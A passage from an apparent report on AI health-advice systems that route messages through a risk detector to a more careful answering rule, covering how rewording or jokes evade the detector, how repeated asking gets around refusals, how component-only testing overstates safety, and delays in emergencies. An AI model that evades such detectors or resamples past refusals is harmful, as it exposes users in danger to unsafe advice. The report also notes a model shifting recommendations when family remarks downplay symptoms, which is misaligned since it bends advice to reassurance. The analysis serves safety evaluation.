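McKenzie and colleagues hand-wrote roughly 100 difficult messages to see what would mislead their probe. It flagged a question about having collected a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered a serious message's score, and so did a harmless request placed before a dangerous one.

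People can mislead a detector this way without meaning to, for example by joking about their chest pain or calling it minor. Reassuring words can also affect the advice itself. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% without such a remark. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

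Users would probably learn to reword their messages to control the switch, though this is an inference. Those who dislike the careful answers would leave out the words that trigger them, and those who want ten answers and a vote would write "emergency". If 5% of ordinary messages triggered voting this way, its cost in the earlier example would rise from about $1,000 to about $4,600 per 100,000 messages. Where refusals vary between samples, people can also get around them by asking repeatedly, and a switch that depends on wording would let them change the decoding method between attempts.

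Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to stop determined attackers who adapt to the detector. Most users aren't attackers, though, and they have less reason to avoid the careful rule if its answers are as useful and friendly as the ordinary ones. Limiting how often one account can trigger the careful rule would control the extra computation, but it could also deny the rule to someone whose real trouble lasts for days.

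#### Safety tests under a different rule

A system with a switch has two decoding rules and a detector, and a test of the careful rule alone will make it look too safe. Suppose the careful rule gives harmful answers to 1% of serious questions and the ordinary rule to 5%. If the detector catches 43% of serious messages, the harm rate that users experience is

$$0.43 \times 1\% + 0.57 \times 5\% \approx 3.3\%$$

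Even this is probably optimistic, because the messages a detector misses are often subtle, and the model handles those badly too. Standard test questions may hide the problem. They tend to state the danger outright, so they would trigger the careful rule nearly every time, while many real messages would not.

The effect of a mismatch between test and product is well documented for other settings. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a description of an asthma attack, 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter from A to D, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times out of 25 in the letter format and all 25 times in its own words, while two Claude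 models were right every time in both formats.

The effect can go the other way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave six models the four emergency descriptions from Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. The models recommended too little care in 17% of answers with the original multiple-choice prompt and 50% in free text. But all the free-text answers scored as too little care had recommended care the same day, and the scoring scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". ChatGPT Health's asthma errors could therefore be partly due to the test. A vote wouldn't have revealed this, because Gemini's 25 wrong answers all gave the same letter.

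Testing parts of a system separately is common and useful for comparing models. Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the instructions Claude receives in its own app, and Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with other models without its classifier, banner or risk mitigation mode. For a system that switches, developers also need to send realistic messages through the finished product, including mild, indirect and badly spelled ones, and report separate harm rates for the messages the detector catches and those it misses.

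#### Delay in emergencies

The careful rule may take longer than a person in danger can wait. More reasoning delays the first word, and a vote isn't finished until enough answers have arrived. If a system requests 11 answers at once and each has a 10% chance of taking more than 20 seconds, there is a 69% chance that at least one will be that slow. Referring the question to a person could take hours at night.

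The detector can add to the delay. McKenzie and colleagues found that some language models classified messages well when they reasoned first, but the researchers judged this too slow for real-time monitoring. OpenAI's move from a slower reasoning model to a faster one for sensitive conversations suggests that speed also matters in practice. However, no study appears to have measured harm from such a delay.

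The system can avoid some of the waiting. With two possible answers and 11 samples, the result is settled once six agree, so the system can ignore the samples that haven't finished. For symptoms such as crushing chest pain or trouble breathing, it can immediately show a short message, written in advance by clinicians, that tells the person to call an ambulance. The longer answer can follow when it is ready.
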